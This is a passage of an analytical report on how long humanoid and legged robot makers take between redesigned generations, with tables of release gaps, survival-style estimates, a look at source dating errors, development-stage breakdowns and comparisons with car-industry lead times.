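Some newer companies have moved much faster, including 1X, which develops a humanoid for homes; Fourier, a Shanghai firm that started with rehabilitation machines; and XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. The dates here run to the end of 2025 and come from general coverage of the launches, so they are less well documented than Honda's.

| Maker | Robots and first showings | Gaps in months |
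|---|---|---|
| 1X | NEO Beta (August 2024), NEO Gamma (February 2025), NEO (October 2025) | 6 and 8 |
| Fourier | GR-1 (July 2023), GR-2 (September 2024), GR-3 (August 2025) | 14 and 11 |
| XPeng | PX5 (October 2023), Iron (November 2024), new Iron (November 2025) | 13 and 12 |

1X has the shortest gaps between robots, but its robots are the hardest to count as separate generations. All three weigh about 30 kg, are similar in height and use tendons to move their joints. NEO Gamma added a knitted suit and ran more quietly, and NEO, the version for sale, has more dexterous hands. These look more like stages in developing one body than three separate designs. If so, the 14 months from NEO Beta to NEO are the time 1X took to turn a public prototype into a product customers could order.

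Fourier's GR-2 is a better example of a fast redesign. It was 10 cm taller than GR-1 and had new actuators and hands. GR-3 changed the proportions again and added a soft outer covering, but Fourier aimed it at care and companionship, so it may be an addition to the line rather than a replacement for GR-2.

XPeng probably redesigned most of the body both times. Iron looked little like PX5, and Iron's successor had a flexible spine, soft skin and new hands. The regular gaps between the robots partly reflect XPeng's event schedule rather than development time, because it showed all three at its autumn technology event. A robot ready in December would have had to wait almost a year for the next event, and one due in December might have been shown early as a rough prototype.

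Still, Fourier and XPeng show that Figure's pace isn't unique. Several companies can unveil a substantially changed humanoid after about a year, at least while they have few customers to support.

### A prototype in five months

Humanoid, a London start-up founded in 2024, reports even shorter development times. Oitzman (2026), in *Humanoid takes seven-month path to HMND 01 Alpha*, puts the time from concept to a working "alpha" prototype at seven months for its wheeled robot and five for its two-legged one. He compares the seven months with a traditional hardware cycle of 18 to 24 months, but gives no source for that range. The company presumably supplied its own times, and Oitzman describes no independent check.

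An alpha is an early prototype that works well enough to test the main ideas. It doesn't have to survive years of use, meet safety rules for work near people or suit a production line. Its builders can machine parts one at a time instead of waiting for moulds. Humanoid's two-legged robot is still a research tool for future household uses. The wheeled version is further along, with three pilot projects and a trial with the car-parts supplier Schaeffler, but it doesn't have to balance on legs.

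It is also unclear when the five months began. "Concept" could mean the first sketch, or a settled plan with the motors already chosen. The engineers compared six leg layouts in simulation before building one, and Oitzman doesn't make clear whether the five months include that work. The two-legged robot may also have used parts and software from the wheeled one. If the published figures are right, their upper bodies must differ, because the wheeled robot has 29 degrees of freedom in its arms and torso alone, as many as the two-legged robot has in its whole body.

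The range of 18 to 24 months is believable for some projects, but it is the wrong comparison for an alpha. The 2016 Atlas may have taken a little over two years. By the estimate given earlier, Figure 03 took roughly 15 months to reach the public, and Cassie's grant lasted 16 months. These robots were at different stages, but all were past a first test of the idea.

First walking prototypes from other new teams are a closer comparison. Figure 01 walked before its maker, Figure, was a year old, and Tesla needed about 13 months if it started when it announced Optimus. Five months is less than half that time, which would still be impressive, but it is a smaller improvement than it would be over 18 to 24 months.

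Companies can achieve similar development times by reusing parts, without changing how they work. Unitree may have done most of the work specific to G1, which went on sale, in about five months. Humanoid employs more than 200 engineers and researchers, so it could also do more tasks at once than a small research group.

The time saved on an alpha may matter less if the later stages take just as long. Agility had years of warehouse experience when it showed Digit 5, but still expected to need about nine more months before the first customers could use one.

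## What do the gaps show when they are put together?

A typical maker takes about two years to show a redesigned successor to a legged or humanoid robot. That estimate includes robots that don't have a successor yet, and without them it falls to about a year and a half. Both figures are rough, and there is no good evidence that the gaps have shortened since 2013.

### Every gap in one table

A few dates are now firmer. *Figure 01 humanoid takes first public steps* (Oitzman, 2023) dates Figure 01's first public walk to 17 October 2023. Intel Capital reports that the robot first walked in May, so it can't have walked at its unveiling, which Gasgoo dates to March. Unitree dates Laikago to September 2017, A1 to January 2020 and Go1 to June 2021. iFixit's *Unitree Go2* dates Go2 to July 2023 and calls it Go1's successor, so the gap between the two is 25 months.

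In the table, an open gap starts at the robot's last redesign and normally runs to 5 December 2026. Unitree's open gaps stop in July 2026, when its catalogue (Unitree, 2026) still listed Go2, B2 and A2, along with humanoids that appear to be G1, H2 and R1. The open gaps for 1X, Fourier and XPeng stop at the end of 2025. A question mark means it is unclear whether most of the body was new.

| Robot | Successor | Dates | Months | Status | Change |
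|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda P2 | P3 | Dec 1996 – Sep 1997 | 9 | Closed | Redesign |
| Honda P3 | ASIMO | Sep 1997 – late 2000 | 38 | Closed | Redesign |
| ASIMO | Running ASIMO | 2000 – 2004/05 | 48–60 | Closed | Redesign? |
| Running ASIMO | Last ASIMO | 2004/05 – 2011 | 72–84 | Closed | Redesign? |
| Last ASIMO | None | 2011 – | Over 175 | Open | – |
| Atlas, tethered | Atlas, battery | Jul 2013 – Jan 2015 | 18 | Closed | Redesign |
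| Atlas, battery | Atlas, smaller | Jan 2015 – Feb 2016 | 13 | Closed | Redesign |
| Atlas, smaller | Atlas, electric | Feb 2016 – Apr 2024 | 98 | Closed | Redesign |
| Atlas, electric | Atlas, product | Apr 2024 – Jan 2026 | 21 | Closed | Redesign |
| Atlas, product | None | Jan 2026 – | 11 | Open | – |
| Spot, original | SpotMini | Feb 2015 – Jun 2016 | 16 | Closed | Redesign |
| SpotMini | SpotMini, 2017 | Jun 2016 – Nov 2017 | 17 | Closed | Redesign? |
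| SpotMini, 2017 | Spot, production | Nov 2017 – Apr 2019 | 17 | Closed | Revision |
| SpotMini, 2017 | None | Nov 2017 – | 109 | Open | – |
| Laikago | AlienGo | Sep 2017 – 2019 | 16–27 | Closed | Redesign |
| AlienGo | A2 | 2019 – 2025 | 60–84 | Closed | Redesign? |
| A2 | None | 2025 – | 7–18 | Open | – |
| A1 | Go1 | Jan 2020 – Jun 2021 | 17 | Closed | Revision? |
| Go1 | Go2 | Jun 2021 – Jul 2023 | 25 | Closed | Redesign |
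| Go2 | None | Jul 2023 – | 36 | Open | – |
| B1 | B2 | 2022 – 2023 | Under 24 | Closed | Redesign |
| B2 | None | 2023 – | 31–42 | Open | – |
| H1 | H2 | Aug 2023 – Oct 2025 | 26 | Closed | Redesign |
| H2 | None | Oct 2025 – | 9 | Open | – |
| G1 | None | May 2024 – | 26 | Open | – |
| R1 | None | Jul 2025 – | 12 | Open | – |
| Cassie | Digit v1 | 2017 – 2019 | 12–36 | Closed | Redesign |
| Digit v1 | Digit v4 | 2019 – Mar 2023 | 13–17 each, on average, for three gaps | Closed | Revisions? |
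| Digit v4 | Digit 5 | Mar 2023 – Sep 2026 | 42 | Closed | Redesign |
| Digit 5 | None | Sep 2026 – | 3 | Open | – |
| Optimus, first | Optimus Gen 2 | Sep 2022 – Dec 2023 | 14 | Closed | Redesign |
| Optimus Gen 2 | Version 2.5 | Dec 2023 – 2025 | 13–24 | Closed | Revision? |
| Optimus Gen 2 | Version 3, not shown | Dec 2023 – | 36 | Open | – |
| Figure 01 | Figure 02 | Oct 2023 – Aug 2024 | 10 | Closed | Redesign |
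| Figure 02 | Figure 03 | Aug 2024 – Oct 2025 | 14 | Closed | Redesign |
| Figure 03 | Figure 04, not shown | Oct 2025 – | 14 | Open | – |
| NEO Beta | NEO Gamma | Aug 2024 – Feb 2025 | 6 | Closed | Revision? |
| NEO Gamma | NEO | Feb 2025 – Oct 2025 | 8 | Closed | Revision? |
| NEO Beta | None | Aug 2024 – | 16 | Open | – |
| Fourier GR-1 | GR-2 | Jul 2023 – Sep 2024 | 14 | Closed | Redesign |
| Fourier GR-2 | GR-3 | Sep 2024 – Aug 2025 | 11 | Closed | Redesign |
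| Fourier GR-3 | None | Aug 2025 – | 4 | Open | – |
| XPeng PX5 | Iron | Oct 2023 – Nov 2024 | 13 | Closed | Redesign |
| XPeng Iron | New Iron | Nov 2024 – Nov 2025 | 12 | Closed | Redesign |
| XPeng new Iron | None | Nov 2025 – | 1 | Open | – |

### Three ways to count

The typical gap depends on which robots count. Under the loosest rule, every named version counts, including the models Unitree added alongside older ones. Under a stricter rule, only successors count, including revisions. Under the strictest, only ground-up redesigns count, meaning robots in which most of the body is new, so the doubtful revisions in the table are treated as revisions and left out. For dates known only to the year, these calculations use the middle of the possible range.

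| Rule | Closed gaps | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every named version | 38 | 14 months | 19 months | 1–98 |
| Successors only | 32 | 16.5 months | 24 months | 6–98 |
| Ground-up redesigns only | 24 | 17.5 months | 31 months | 9–98 |

A stricter rule for what counts as a new generation changes the median gap by only three and a half months. It raises the mean by more than half, because it combines some gaps as well as removing others. For example, A1 to Go1 took 17 months and Go1 to Go2 took 25, but if Go1 was only a revision, they become a single gap of 42 months. If the early Digits were all one generation, Agility went between 81 and 92 months without a redesign.

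The strictest rule is the best one for measuring how fast makers redesign a robot's body, but it relies partly on makers' descriptions of their own work, and a company selling a new robot has little reason to call it a revision. In Digital Trends' *Figure’s latest robot is already in testing at a BMW plant* (2024), Brett Adcock called Figure 02 "a ground-up redesign", and Figure used the same phrase for Figure 03.

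### Why unfinished gaps matter

All of those medians leave out the open gaps. Seven robots that first appeared in 2023 show how much this matters. Counting only redesigns, Figure 01, PX5, GR-1 and H1 had successors after 10, 13, 14 and 26 months, while Go2, B2 and Optimus Gen 2 still had none after about three years. The median of the four completed gaps is 13.5 months, but the median of all seven is 26 months. A gap that began in 2023 can be complete today only if it was fairly short, so a list of completed gaps mostly contains the fast replacements.

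The Kaplan–Meier method deals with this by treating each open gap as a minimum. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates the share of gaps that last beyond a given month, S(t), by multiplying together the shares that survived each earlier step:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

At each step, n is the number of gaps known to have lasted at least that long, and d is the number that ended in that month. An open gap counts in n up to its length so far and never counts in d.

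Under the strictest rule there are 39 gaps, 24 closed and 15 open. The shortest closed gap is Honda's, which lasted nine months from P2 to P3. Three open gaps are shorter than that, so 36 remain at month 9. When Honda's gap ends, 35/36 of them, or 97%, are still running. H2 had also gone nine months without a successor when Unitree published its catalogue, so it drops out next. That leaves 34 gaps at month 10, when Figure 02 replaces Figure 01. The share still running then falls to 35/36 × 33/34, or 94%.

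| Month | Gaps still being followed | Gaps that end | Share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 34 | 1 | 94% |
| 11 | 33 | 1 | 92% |
| 12 | 31 | 2 | 86% |
| 13 | 27 | 2 | 79% |
| 14 | 25 | 3 | 70% |
| 16 | 21 | 1 | 66% |
| 17 | 19 | 1 | 63% |
| 18 | 18 | 1 | 59% |
| 21 | 17 | 1 | 56% |
| 22 | 16 | 1 | 52% |
| 24 | 15 | 1 | 49% |

The estimated median gap is 24 months, compared with 17.5 months for the closed gaps alone. An estimated 40% of gaps last more than 38 months and 10% more than 98 months.

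Uncertain dates could move the median to anywhere between 21 and 27 months, and it would fall to 18 if all the doubtful revisions were really redesigns. Because there are few gaps, the usual 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 17 to 54 months. Even this is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all the gaps as independent when many come from the same maker.

The method also assumes that robots with open gaps are as likely to be replaced as others that have lasted equally long. That isn't true of ASIMO, which is unlikely ever to have a successor, though leaving it out doesn't change the median. It may not be true of Spot either, if Boston Dynamics has decided to keep the body as it is.

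### Have the gaps shortened since 2013?

When open gaps are included, the median time between redesigns is almost the same for older and newer robots. The Kaplan–Meier median is 22 months for robots first shown between 2013 and 2019, and 21 months for those first shown since 2020. The completed gaps alone suggest a larger drop, from a median of 22 months to 14, but the newer robots have had less time to build up long gaps, and 13 of their 24 gaps are still open.

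Individual makers aren't clearly releasing new generations faster either. The current gaps at Figure and Tesla are already at least as long as their earlier ones, and the shortest Atlas gap came immediately before the longest. The public sees new humanoids far more often than in 2013, in large part because more companies make them.

These figures can't rule out a real change, though. An 80% chance of detecting a halving of the typical gap would require about 65 completed gaps, split evenly between the periods, according to a standard formula for comparing two groups of this kind. There are only 20, so a moderate speed-up or slowdown since 2013 could easily have gone undetected.

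### How wrong dates spread

Several online databases, which would be a quicker source for a table like this, contain errors large enough to change the results. Humanoid Intel's *Figure 02* dates that robot's unveiling to the CES trade show in January 2024, and Humanoid Intel's *Figure 03* dates its successor's to November 2025, which would make the gap 22 months. But Oitzman (2024), in *Figure 02 humanoid robot is ready to get to work*, reported the Figure 02 launch on the day it happened, 6 August 2024, and Robotics and Automation News covered Figure 03 on 9 October 2025, so the correct gap is 14 months.

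The wrong date for Figure 02 also cuts the gap before it from 10 months to three. This makes Figure's second gap look seven times as long as its first, when it was less than 50% longer. The average of the two gaps hardly changes, from 12 months to 12.5, so checking only the average would miss the error.

Many mistakes come from dating the wrong event or the wrong robot. iFixit's *Boston Dynamics Spot* says the company revealed Spot on 23 June 2016, but the robot it revealed that day was SpotMini. Robohub's *Introducing Spot, a new smaller 4-legged robot from Boston Dynamics* (2015) had described the original Spot more than a year earlier. Product Hunt's *Atlas* gives a launch date of 23 August 2015, which matches no version of the robot and may be the day someone added Atlas to the site.

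*US Challengers* (2026), a chapter of an online survey, makes a more serious mistake about Optimus. It dates the start of mass production of version 3 to 21 January 2026, nine months before Tesla announced that production had begun. Using that date as the launch would turn an unfinished gap, 36 months so far, into a completed gap of 25 months. The chapter also says Figure has had five generations of humanoid in four years but names only three. The number may come from Figure's robot hands, which have had five generations.

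Missing entries cause errors too. *Industry Timeline* lists Figure 02 but not Figure 03, although its entries continue into 2026, so a reader could think the gap after Figure 02 had not yet ended.

Makers' own pages are usually better sources for dates, but they aren't always right. A Boston Dynamics timeline lists the hydraulic Atlas under 2023, ten years after its debut. Using 2023 as the launch date would reduce the 98-month wait for the electric Atlas to 15 months at most. Unitree dates Laikago to September 2017, which is more specific than the 2016 given in Humanoid Guide's *Unitree Robotics* or the 2018 given in Robotics Center (2026).

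About 12 hours after 中财网 gave the wrong year for large-scale production of Optimus, the same mistake appeared in 尝鲜派 (2026), *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？*, which also gives the correct year further down. The second writer may have copied the first or used the same faulty source, so the two articles don't count as independent confirmations.

No published dataset seems to list when legged robots were first shown, with a source for each date and a note on how much of the body changed. Robocho links each of Spot's specifications to a source, and doing the same for the dates robots were first shown would prevent most of these errors.

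### What the records say about the fastest possible redesign

Even a perfect list of dates would give only an upper limit on the shortest possible development time. That limit is the shortest development on record, and the true minimum could be far below it.

New Atlas reported that Figure 01 walked within 12 months of development, which Adcock believed was a record. Humanoid, a London start-up, later reported five months for its two-legged prototype. If that figure covers the whole development, the shortest possible time to a first walking prototype is five months or less. Just as Figure 01 couldn't have shown in 2023 that five months was possible, Humanoid's result can't show whether a prototype could be built in three months.

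The upper limit is higher for robots designed for volume production. It is about 15 months if the rough estimate for Figure 03 is right. Unitree spent about five months on work specific to G1, but this doesn't lower the limit because those months don't cover a complete development.

The interval between releases doesn't set even an upper limit on development time, because a robot released soon after its predecessor may have been in development for much longer, as may have happened with the 2016 Atlas. A long interval isn't evidence that development has to take long either, since most of it may pass before serious work begins, as seems to have happened with H2. Robotics Center bases its description of Unitree's development as fast on a different period, the months between announcing a robot and shipping it, which can begin after most of the design work is done.

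## Where do the months inside one redesign go?

Engineers have designed and built first humanoid prototypes in about 5 to 15 months, but no maker has published a full timetable of the steps. The partial records suggest that testing a robot and preparing it for production can take longer than designing it.

### Prototypes with published times

| Robot | What the period covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
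| Asimov legs | Start to first walking, with no upper body | Under 100 days |
| HMND 01 Alpha, two-legged | Initial design to working prototype | 5 months |
| Valkyrie | Start of design to first assembly | 9 months |
| WALK-MAN | Design and construction | 11 months |
| ESCHER | Whole development | 4 years |

NASA built Valkyrie, an electric humanoid, for the DARPA Robotics Challenge. Design began in October 2012 and the first assembly ended in July 2013, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Happened to NASA's Valkyrie Robot at the DRC Trials*. NASA's *Valkyrie* (2023) gives 15 months for designing and building the robot, which probably includes the time up to the contest's trials in December 2013.

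Universities and institutes developed two other robots in the table, both aimed at the same contest. *WALK-MAN* (Tsagarakis, Caldwell and colleagues, 2017) describes an Italian humanoid that weighed 132 kg. *Team VALOR's ESCHER* (Knabe and colleagues, 2017) presents the robot as the culmination of four years' work at Virginia Tech. The five-month figure for the HMND 01 Alpha comes from its maker, Humanoid (2025).

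The teams started from different positions. Menlo's *How we built humanoid legs from the ground up in 100 days* says the Asimov team bought its actuators ready-made. Valkyrie's project manager traced many of its parts to earlier NASA machines, although IEEE Spectrum calls the design completely new. According to Radford (2014), in *Valkyrie, NASA's New Humanoid*, the hip and knee actuators came from an exoskeleton, while the arm actuators, hands and battery descended from the humanoid Robonaut 2. NASA's engineers improved several of these parts but didn't have to invent them in nine months.

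### Requirements, layout and detailed design

A redesign starts with deciding what the robot must do. WALK-MAN's designers took their requirements from the contest rules and from discussions with Italian civil defence. They then decided where to put the joints and motors. Moving the knee motor up the thigh, from 36 cm below the hip joint to 10 cm below it, roughly halved the thigh's inertia, so the robot could swing its leg faster. None of these teams reports how long the layout alone took.

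The layout and the actuators depend on each other. Menlo's designers began with the largest motor the legs needed and worked out the limb lengths from it, which meant the smallest robot they could make was 1.2 m tall. A team that already has its motors can therefore fix the layout early, but a team designing new ones has to work from estimated sizes and correct them later.

Engineers can't design the frame until they know each actuator's size, mounting points and loads. Some electronics work can proceed at the same time, but WALK-MAN has a stack of three circuit boards behind each motor, so the board and actuator designers had to share the same few centimetres. None of these accounts gives separate durations for actuators, frame or electronics.

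Programmers can start work before the robot is built. WALK-MAN's programmers had about ten months, and at first they ran their code on a simulated robot, using the same interface the real one later used. A master's student wrote the program for driving a car in less than two weeks.

Working in parallel can also go wrong, because each group has to guess what the other will deliver. WALK-MAN's joints contain a metal bar that twists slightly under load, and its designers chose a soft bar to suit a torque-control method. The programmers didn't finish that method in time. Their fallback worked badly with soft joints, so the team raised the stiffness of the strongest joints from about 2,500 to as much as 6,000 newton-metres per radian. The robot could then walk, but it adapted less well to small bumps. The team avoided redesigning the whole actuator because the bars had been designed to be easy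 to change.

*Humanoid Robot Co-Design* (2023) argues that the usual approach of treating the body and its controller as separate problems leads to a slow cycle of repeated changes. Its method chooses leg dimensions and walking motions together.

### Parts, assembly and first steps

Once the drawings are ready, the team waits for parts. ToddlerBot's *Getting Started (Hardware)*, the build guide for a small open-source humanoid, advises ordering the circuit boards first because they take around ten days to arrive. Some of Figure's parts each spent more than a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine. Custom motors and gearboxes may take longer, but none of these teams gives a delivery time for them.

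Having more parts makes a delay more likely. The recycling company Re-Teck estimates that a typical humanoid has 10,000 to 15,000 parts, including 20 to 40 motors, according to 凤凰网's *宁可熔掉也不卖，Figure到底在怕什么？* (2026). Suppose 200 of them are custom, and each has a 99% chance of arriving on time. If the delays are independent, the chance that all 200 arrive on time is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Makers can save time by ordering some parts before the whole design is final. Gasgoo reports that parts for Figure 04 began to arrive just as Figure declared the design finished, so the company probably ordered some of them early.

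Small teams can avoid much of the wait for parts by printing them. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) describes a robot with a body and gearboxes that an ordinary desktop 3D printer can make. K-Scale Labs, an American start-up, built five versions of its first humanoid in three months while fixing problems with assembly, weak parts, motor torque and the gripper. But printed plastic is harder to use at high loads. K-Scale's joints were rated at only 3 to 12 newton-metres, while the strongest in WALK-MAN could briefly reach at least 270.

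The time from assembly to walking varies widely. The company Humanoid reports that its robot walked stably 48 hours after final assembly, and says this normally takes weeks or months. By mid-2014, about a year after it was first assembled, Valkyrie had reached only basic walking.

Most of the delays IEEE Spectrum describes in that year had little to do with the robot's mechanics. The team spent much of the time after July on the robot's soft covering, which took time away from its software. The US government's 16-day shutdown in October 2013 delayed the project by a month because contractors needed time to restart work. At the trials, a program for managing network traffic blocked the operators' commands, and Valkyrie scored no points.

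### Tests and corrections

WALK-MAN's prototype was ready four months before the contest's finals, but that was too little time to test it properly. The team installed the onboard power source a week before the robot left for the contest. On both days of the finals, a fault in the power board cut the electricity at the door-opening task, and the robot fell over. The falls did no damage but ended both runs. Tsagarakis and colleagues acknowledge that the 11-month schedule left little time to revise the design, and that the team sometimes had to accept choices it hadn't fully evaluated.

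Some faults appear only when the whole assembly moves. Menlo had mounted the hip motor at about 45 degrees to spread the weight of the upper body. Tests over the full range of movement showed that the hip couldn't bend far enough for the robot to sit properly, so the designers decided to mount the motor horizontally. They also planned to replace the aluminium ankle pivots with steel ones and to prevent missing holes in parts. Drilling a missing hole may take minutes, but turning the hip motor also affects the pelvis around it. Menlo doesn't say how long the corrections will take.

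Problems caused by wear take longer to find. Researchers at IHMC, a Florida institute that took over much of the work on Valkyrie's control, judged the robot fairly reliable but still wanted extensive cycle testing, in which a machine repeats a movement until something fails. If a joint has to last 10,000 hours, running it nonstop for that long takes almost 14 months. Testing ten joints at once shows how much they differ but doesn't shorten the test.

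Engineers can shorten such a test by raising the load or temperature. If this makes the joint wear five times as fast, the test takes less than three months instead of 14. But engineers need to know how strongly heat and load affect wear, and too much of either can cause failures that would never happen in normal use.

Other tests are slow only because of how people schedule them. Figure 02 took 25 weeks to run for 1,250 hours at BMW because it worked 50 hours a week. It could have reached the same total in seven and a half weeks by running around the clock, not counting time for charging and repairs.

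### The critical path

Some steps in a redesign overlap, so adding up their durations overstates how long the redesign takes. The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the earliest date the project can finish. The durations in this example are invented.

| Step | Months needed | Must wait for | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and layout | 2 | – | 0 | 2 |
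| Actuators | 4 | Layout | 2 | 6 |
| Frame | 2 | Actuators | 6 | 8 |
| Electronics | 3 | Layout | 2 | 5 |
| Control software, in simulation | 6 | Layout | 2 | 8 |
| Ordering and making parts | 2 | Frame, electronics | 8 | 10 |
| Assembly and bring-up | 1 | Parts, software | 10 | 11 |
| Tests | 3 | Bring-up | 11 | 14 |
| Small corrections | 2 | Tests | 14 | 16 |

The steps add up to 25 months, but the team finishes in 16 because some of them overlap. The critical path runs through the layout (2 months), actuators (4), frame (2), parts (2), bring-up (1), tests (3) and corrections (2). The electronics could take three months longer, or the software two months longer, without delaying the robot.

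Writing the software twice as fast would save no time. Buying ready-made actuators would remove four months of work but shorten the redesign by only two, because the parts would arrive in month 7 and bring-up would have to wait until month 8 for the software. The new critical path would run through the software and last 14 months (2 + 6 + 1 + 3 + 2).

A serious fault delays the project far more than a small one because the team has to repeat earlier stages. If the tests show that the frame is wrong, the team needs two months to redesign it, two to get parts, one for bring-up and three to repeat the tests. These eight months replace the two for small corrections, so the project takes 22 months instead of 16.

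### Why hands take so long

A robot hand must fit many moving parts into very little space. According to Radford, the forearm and hand of NASA's Valkyrie together weigh 3.6 kg and contain electronics for nine motors, 24 touch sensors and 13 joint position sensors, among other things. The hand had only six degrees of freedom. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* describes a newer hand with 25 joints.

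Designers can free up space in the fingers by putting the motors in the forearm and pulling the fingers with tendons. Rob Knight, a designer of robot hands, told Humanoid.guide that tendons perform better but are "a pain to assemble and maintain".

Hands also touch things all day. In *CRAFT*, Lin, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe that impacts concentrate at the finger joints, while the rigid links between them carry most of the load, so their hand has soft material at the joints and hard links. Its joint surfaces roll against each other. WALK-MAN's fingers had rolling joints too, but Tesla abandoned a hand with such joints because it didn't work, so a mechanism that suits a research hand may still be hard to turn into a product.

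WALK-MAN's designers adapted an existing research hand and drove all 19 of its joints with one motor. The hand could hold a drill, turn a valve and grip a steering wheel, but it couldn't move each finger independently. Simplifying the hand this way probably helped them finish the robot in 11 months. A maker that wants a robot to do fine work with separate fingers can't simplify the hand as much.

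None of these sources gives the time from the first drawing of a hand to a version that lasts. In the worked example, suppose the hand takes eight months to design after the layout, and then two months for parts. It would arrive in month 12, two months after the rest of the body was ready, and the project would take 18 months. If the hand then failed and needed a second design, it would delay the robot again.

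The maker can avoid this by getting the new body working with an old hand, if it fits. It can then develop hands on a separate schedule, as has happened with Atlas. 1X was likewise still developing NEO's hand in 2026, after showing the version of the robot it meant to sell.

### From a prototype to one robot an hour

Figure 03 is the best-documented example of the next stage. Its predecessor, a prototype, had many parts machined from solid metal. Figure says that parts that had taken more than a week to machine now take less than 20 seconds in a steel mould. At one part a week, a cutting machine could make about 52 a year, so a factory building 12,000 robots a year would need around 230 machines for each such part, while one mould could make all 12,000 in under three days.

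But toolmakers have to make the mould first, and they can't finish it until the designers have settled the shape of the part. Figure hasn't disclosed how long its tools took to make, but it says the switch required a large upfront investment, which makes later changes to the parts less attractive. The redesign seems to have paid off, as Koetsier reports that a Figure 03 costs 90% less than a Figure 02.

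Finding suppliers was another slow step. Figure found no established supply chain for humanoids, so it designed most of the robot itself and looked for firms to make the individual parts. It needed more than three dozen kinds of component, some requiring specialised work such as winding motors. Figure describes the search as a year-long effort. If the year ended when the company launched the robot in October 2025, the search began about five months before it announced the finished design and overlapped with the design work.

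Making robots quickly then exposed quality problems. Figure checked the parts from hundreds of suppliers and set up more than 50 inspection points along the production line. Each finished robot goes through over 80 functional tests. By the end of April 2026, more than 80% of robots passed on the first attempt, and the factory had gone from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days.

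A fault in any module can make a robot fail, so a pass rate of 80% is compatible with 99.3% of the battery packs passing first time. If a robot contained 32 modules, each with an independent 0.7% chance of a fault that appeared only at the end, about 80% of robots would have no such fault (0.993³² ≈ 0.80).

Running more robots for longer also revealed failures that Figure says were "invisible at a smaller scale". Figure doesn't identify them, but a few prototypes can miss a rare defect. If a defect affects one robot in 200, the chance of seeing it at least once is 5% with ten robots and 83% with 350, roughly the number Figure had delivered by then. A larger fleet helps less with a part that fails only after 5,000 hours, because some robot still has to run that long.

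Makers need a large fleet to find rare defects, but they can't build one cheaply until they have paid for the moulds.

By the estimate given earlier, Figure spent about eight months designing Figure 03, another seven getting it ready to show, and roughly six more reaching a production rate of one robot an hour. About 13 of those 21 months came after the company had announced the design, although it had started preparing for production much earlier.

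### Physical limits and other delays

An endurance test must run for enough hours or cycles to wear the joint, and a trial of how the robot behaves over a full battery charge must last as long as the charge. Cutting a metal part also takes time, though a maker with more machines can cut several parts at once. Extra money speeds up this work only until each joint has its own test rig and each part its own machine.

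Delivery time is mostly time spent waiting in queues. A robot maker can shorten the wait by paying for priority, keeping spare parts in stock or doing the work itself. Qualifying a supplier takes time partly because of queues and partly because someone has to make sample parts and test them.

Staff shortages are harder to classify, because adding people also adds coordination work. Menlo had people developing the legs, arms and head in parallel, which its modular design made easier. NASA had 35 designers working on Valkyrie, and IEEE Spectrum describes collaboration on that scale as a challenge in itself.

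Decisions take time too, and a team in a hurry may avoid them. NASA's designers didn't know which sensors Valkyrie would need, so they fitted everything they could, including three laser scanners and ten cameras. Most of WALK-MAN's team preferred a two-armed method for turning valves, but with the deadline close they settled for one arm, which was quicker to program and good enough for the contest.

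In these accounts, people and organisation caused far more of the reported delays than physical limits did. That may be because most of the robots were prototypes built to a deadline, which left little time for endurance tests, where wear would have caused the most delay.

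## Do cars and other machines show that redesign time can be cut?

American and European car makers took about five years to develop a new model in the 1980s, and Chinese makers now take about two. So a long gap between robot generations doesn't prove that a redesign has to take that long. But some of the most recent reductions in car development time came from shorter testing, which robot makers may not want to copy.

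### Japan's lead in the 1980s

The most detailed evidence is almost 40 years old. In *Product Development in the World Auto Industry*, Clark, Chew and Fujimoto (1987) compared 29 projects at 20 companies. Each project produced an entirely new car or one with more than half its parts new, which is close to this report's definition of a generation. They timed each project from the first work on the concept until the car went on sale.

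| Where the car was developed | Projects | Average months | Range in months | Average engineering hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 12 | 42.6 | 35–51 | 1.2 million |
| United States | 6 | 61.9 | 50–77 | 3.5 million |
| Europe | 11 | 62.6 | 46–97 | 3.6 million |

The companies chose which projects to submit and tended to pick successes, so typical projects may have been slower. The Japanese cars were also cheaper, and cheaper cars took less time to develop. After Clark and colleagues adjusted for price and for how much of the engineering each maker did itself, their estimate of the Japanese lead fell from 20 months to about 13. Clark and Fujimoto (1989) estimated it at about 12 months in *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development*.

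Part of the explanation was that Japanese makers relied more on suppliers for engineering. Parts that suppliers had at least partly engineered made up 70% of Japanese makers' spending on parts, compared with 19% for American makers.

Japanese companies also overlapped more of the work. Their toolmakers began designing the dies for the body panels before the first prototype was complete, while American and European toolmakers waited. Starting early can waste work if a panel later changes shape. Japanese engineers reduced that risk by releasing unfinished drawings and talking to the toolmakers constantly. American projects overlapped their engineering stages almost as much but relied on large formal meetings. Late design changes accounted for 30% to 50% of the cost of American body dies, compared with 10% to 20% in Japan. Half of the American cars came out late.

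Larger teams took longer, even after Clark and colleagues allowed for the car's size and price. The Japanese teams had about 485 engineers and the others about 900. Projects run by one powerful manager also seemed faster than those split between departments, but only four projects had such a manager.

The extra speed doesn't seem to have harmed quality. The researchers also followed the start of production at 12 of the companies. Japanese factories returned to their normal quality after 1.4 months on average, American ones after 11 and European ones after 12.

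Other makers then copied these methods. *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry*, a follow-up study from the 1990s, attributes large improvements at American and European firms to changes in overlap, project management and suppliers' roles. *Shortening Lead Time through Early Problem Solving* (Fujimoto, 1997) describes a "reverse catch-up", especially by American companies. By 2004 an all-new car took 36 months from concept to production in North America, 32 in Europe and 29 in Japan, according to a survey of executives reported by WardsAuto.

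American makers had therefore cut their time from 62 months to 36 in about 20 years. The 62 months include roughly four between the start of production and the start of sales, so the comparable drop was closer to 22 months. Anyone who looked only at American and European cars in 1985 could easily have mistaken five years for the minimum.

### Two years or less in China

Chinese electric-car makers now launch new models in about 24 months, while mass-market makers take up to 45, according to McKinsey's *Racing to EV production*. Mwanaspoti's *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla in the dust*, a Reuters report, gives times as short as 18 months for an all-new or redesigned car. Some companies have tried to do it in 12 months, according to Gasgoo's *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026).

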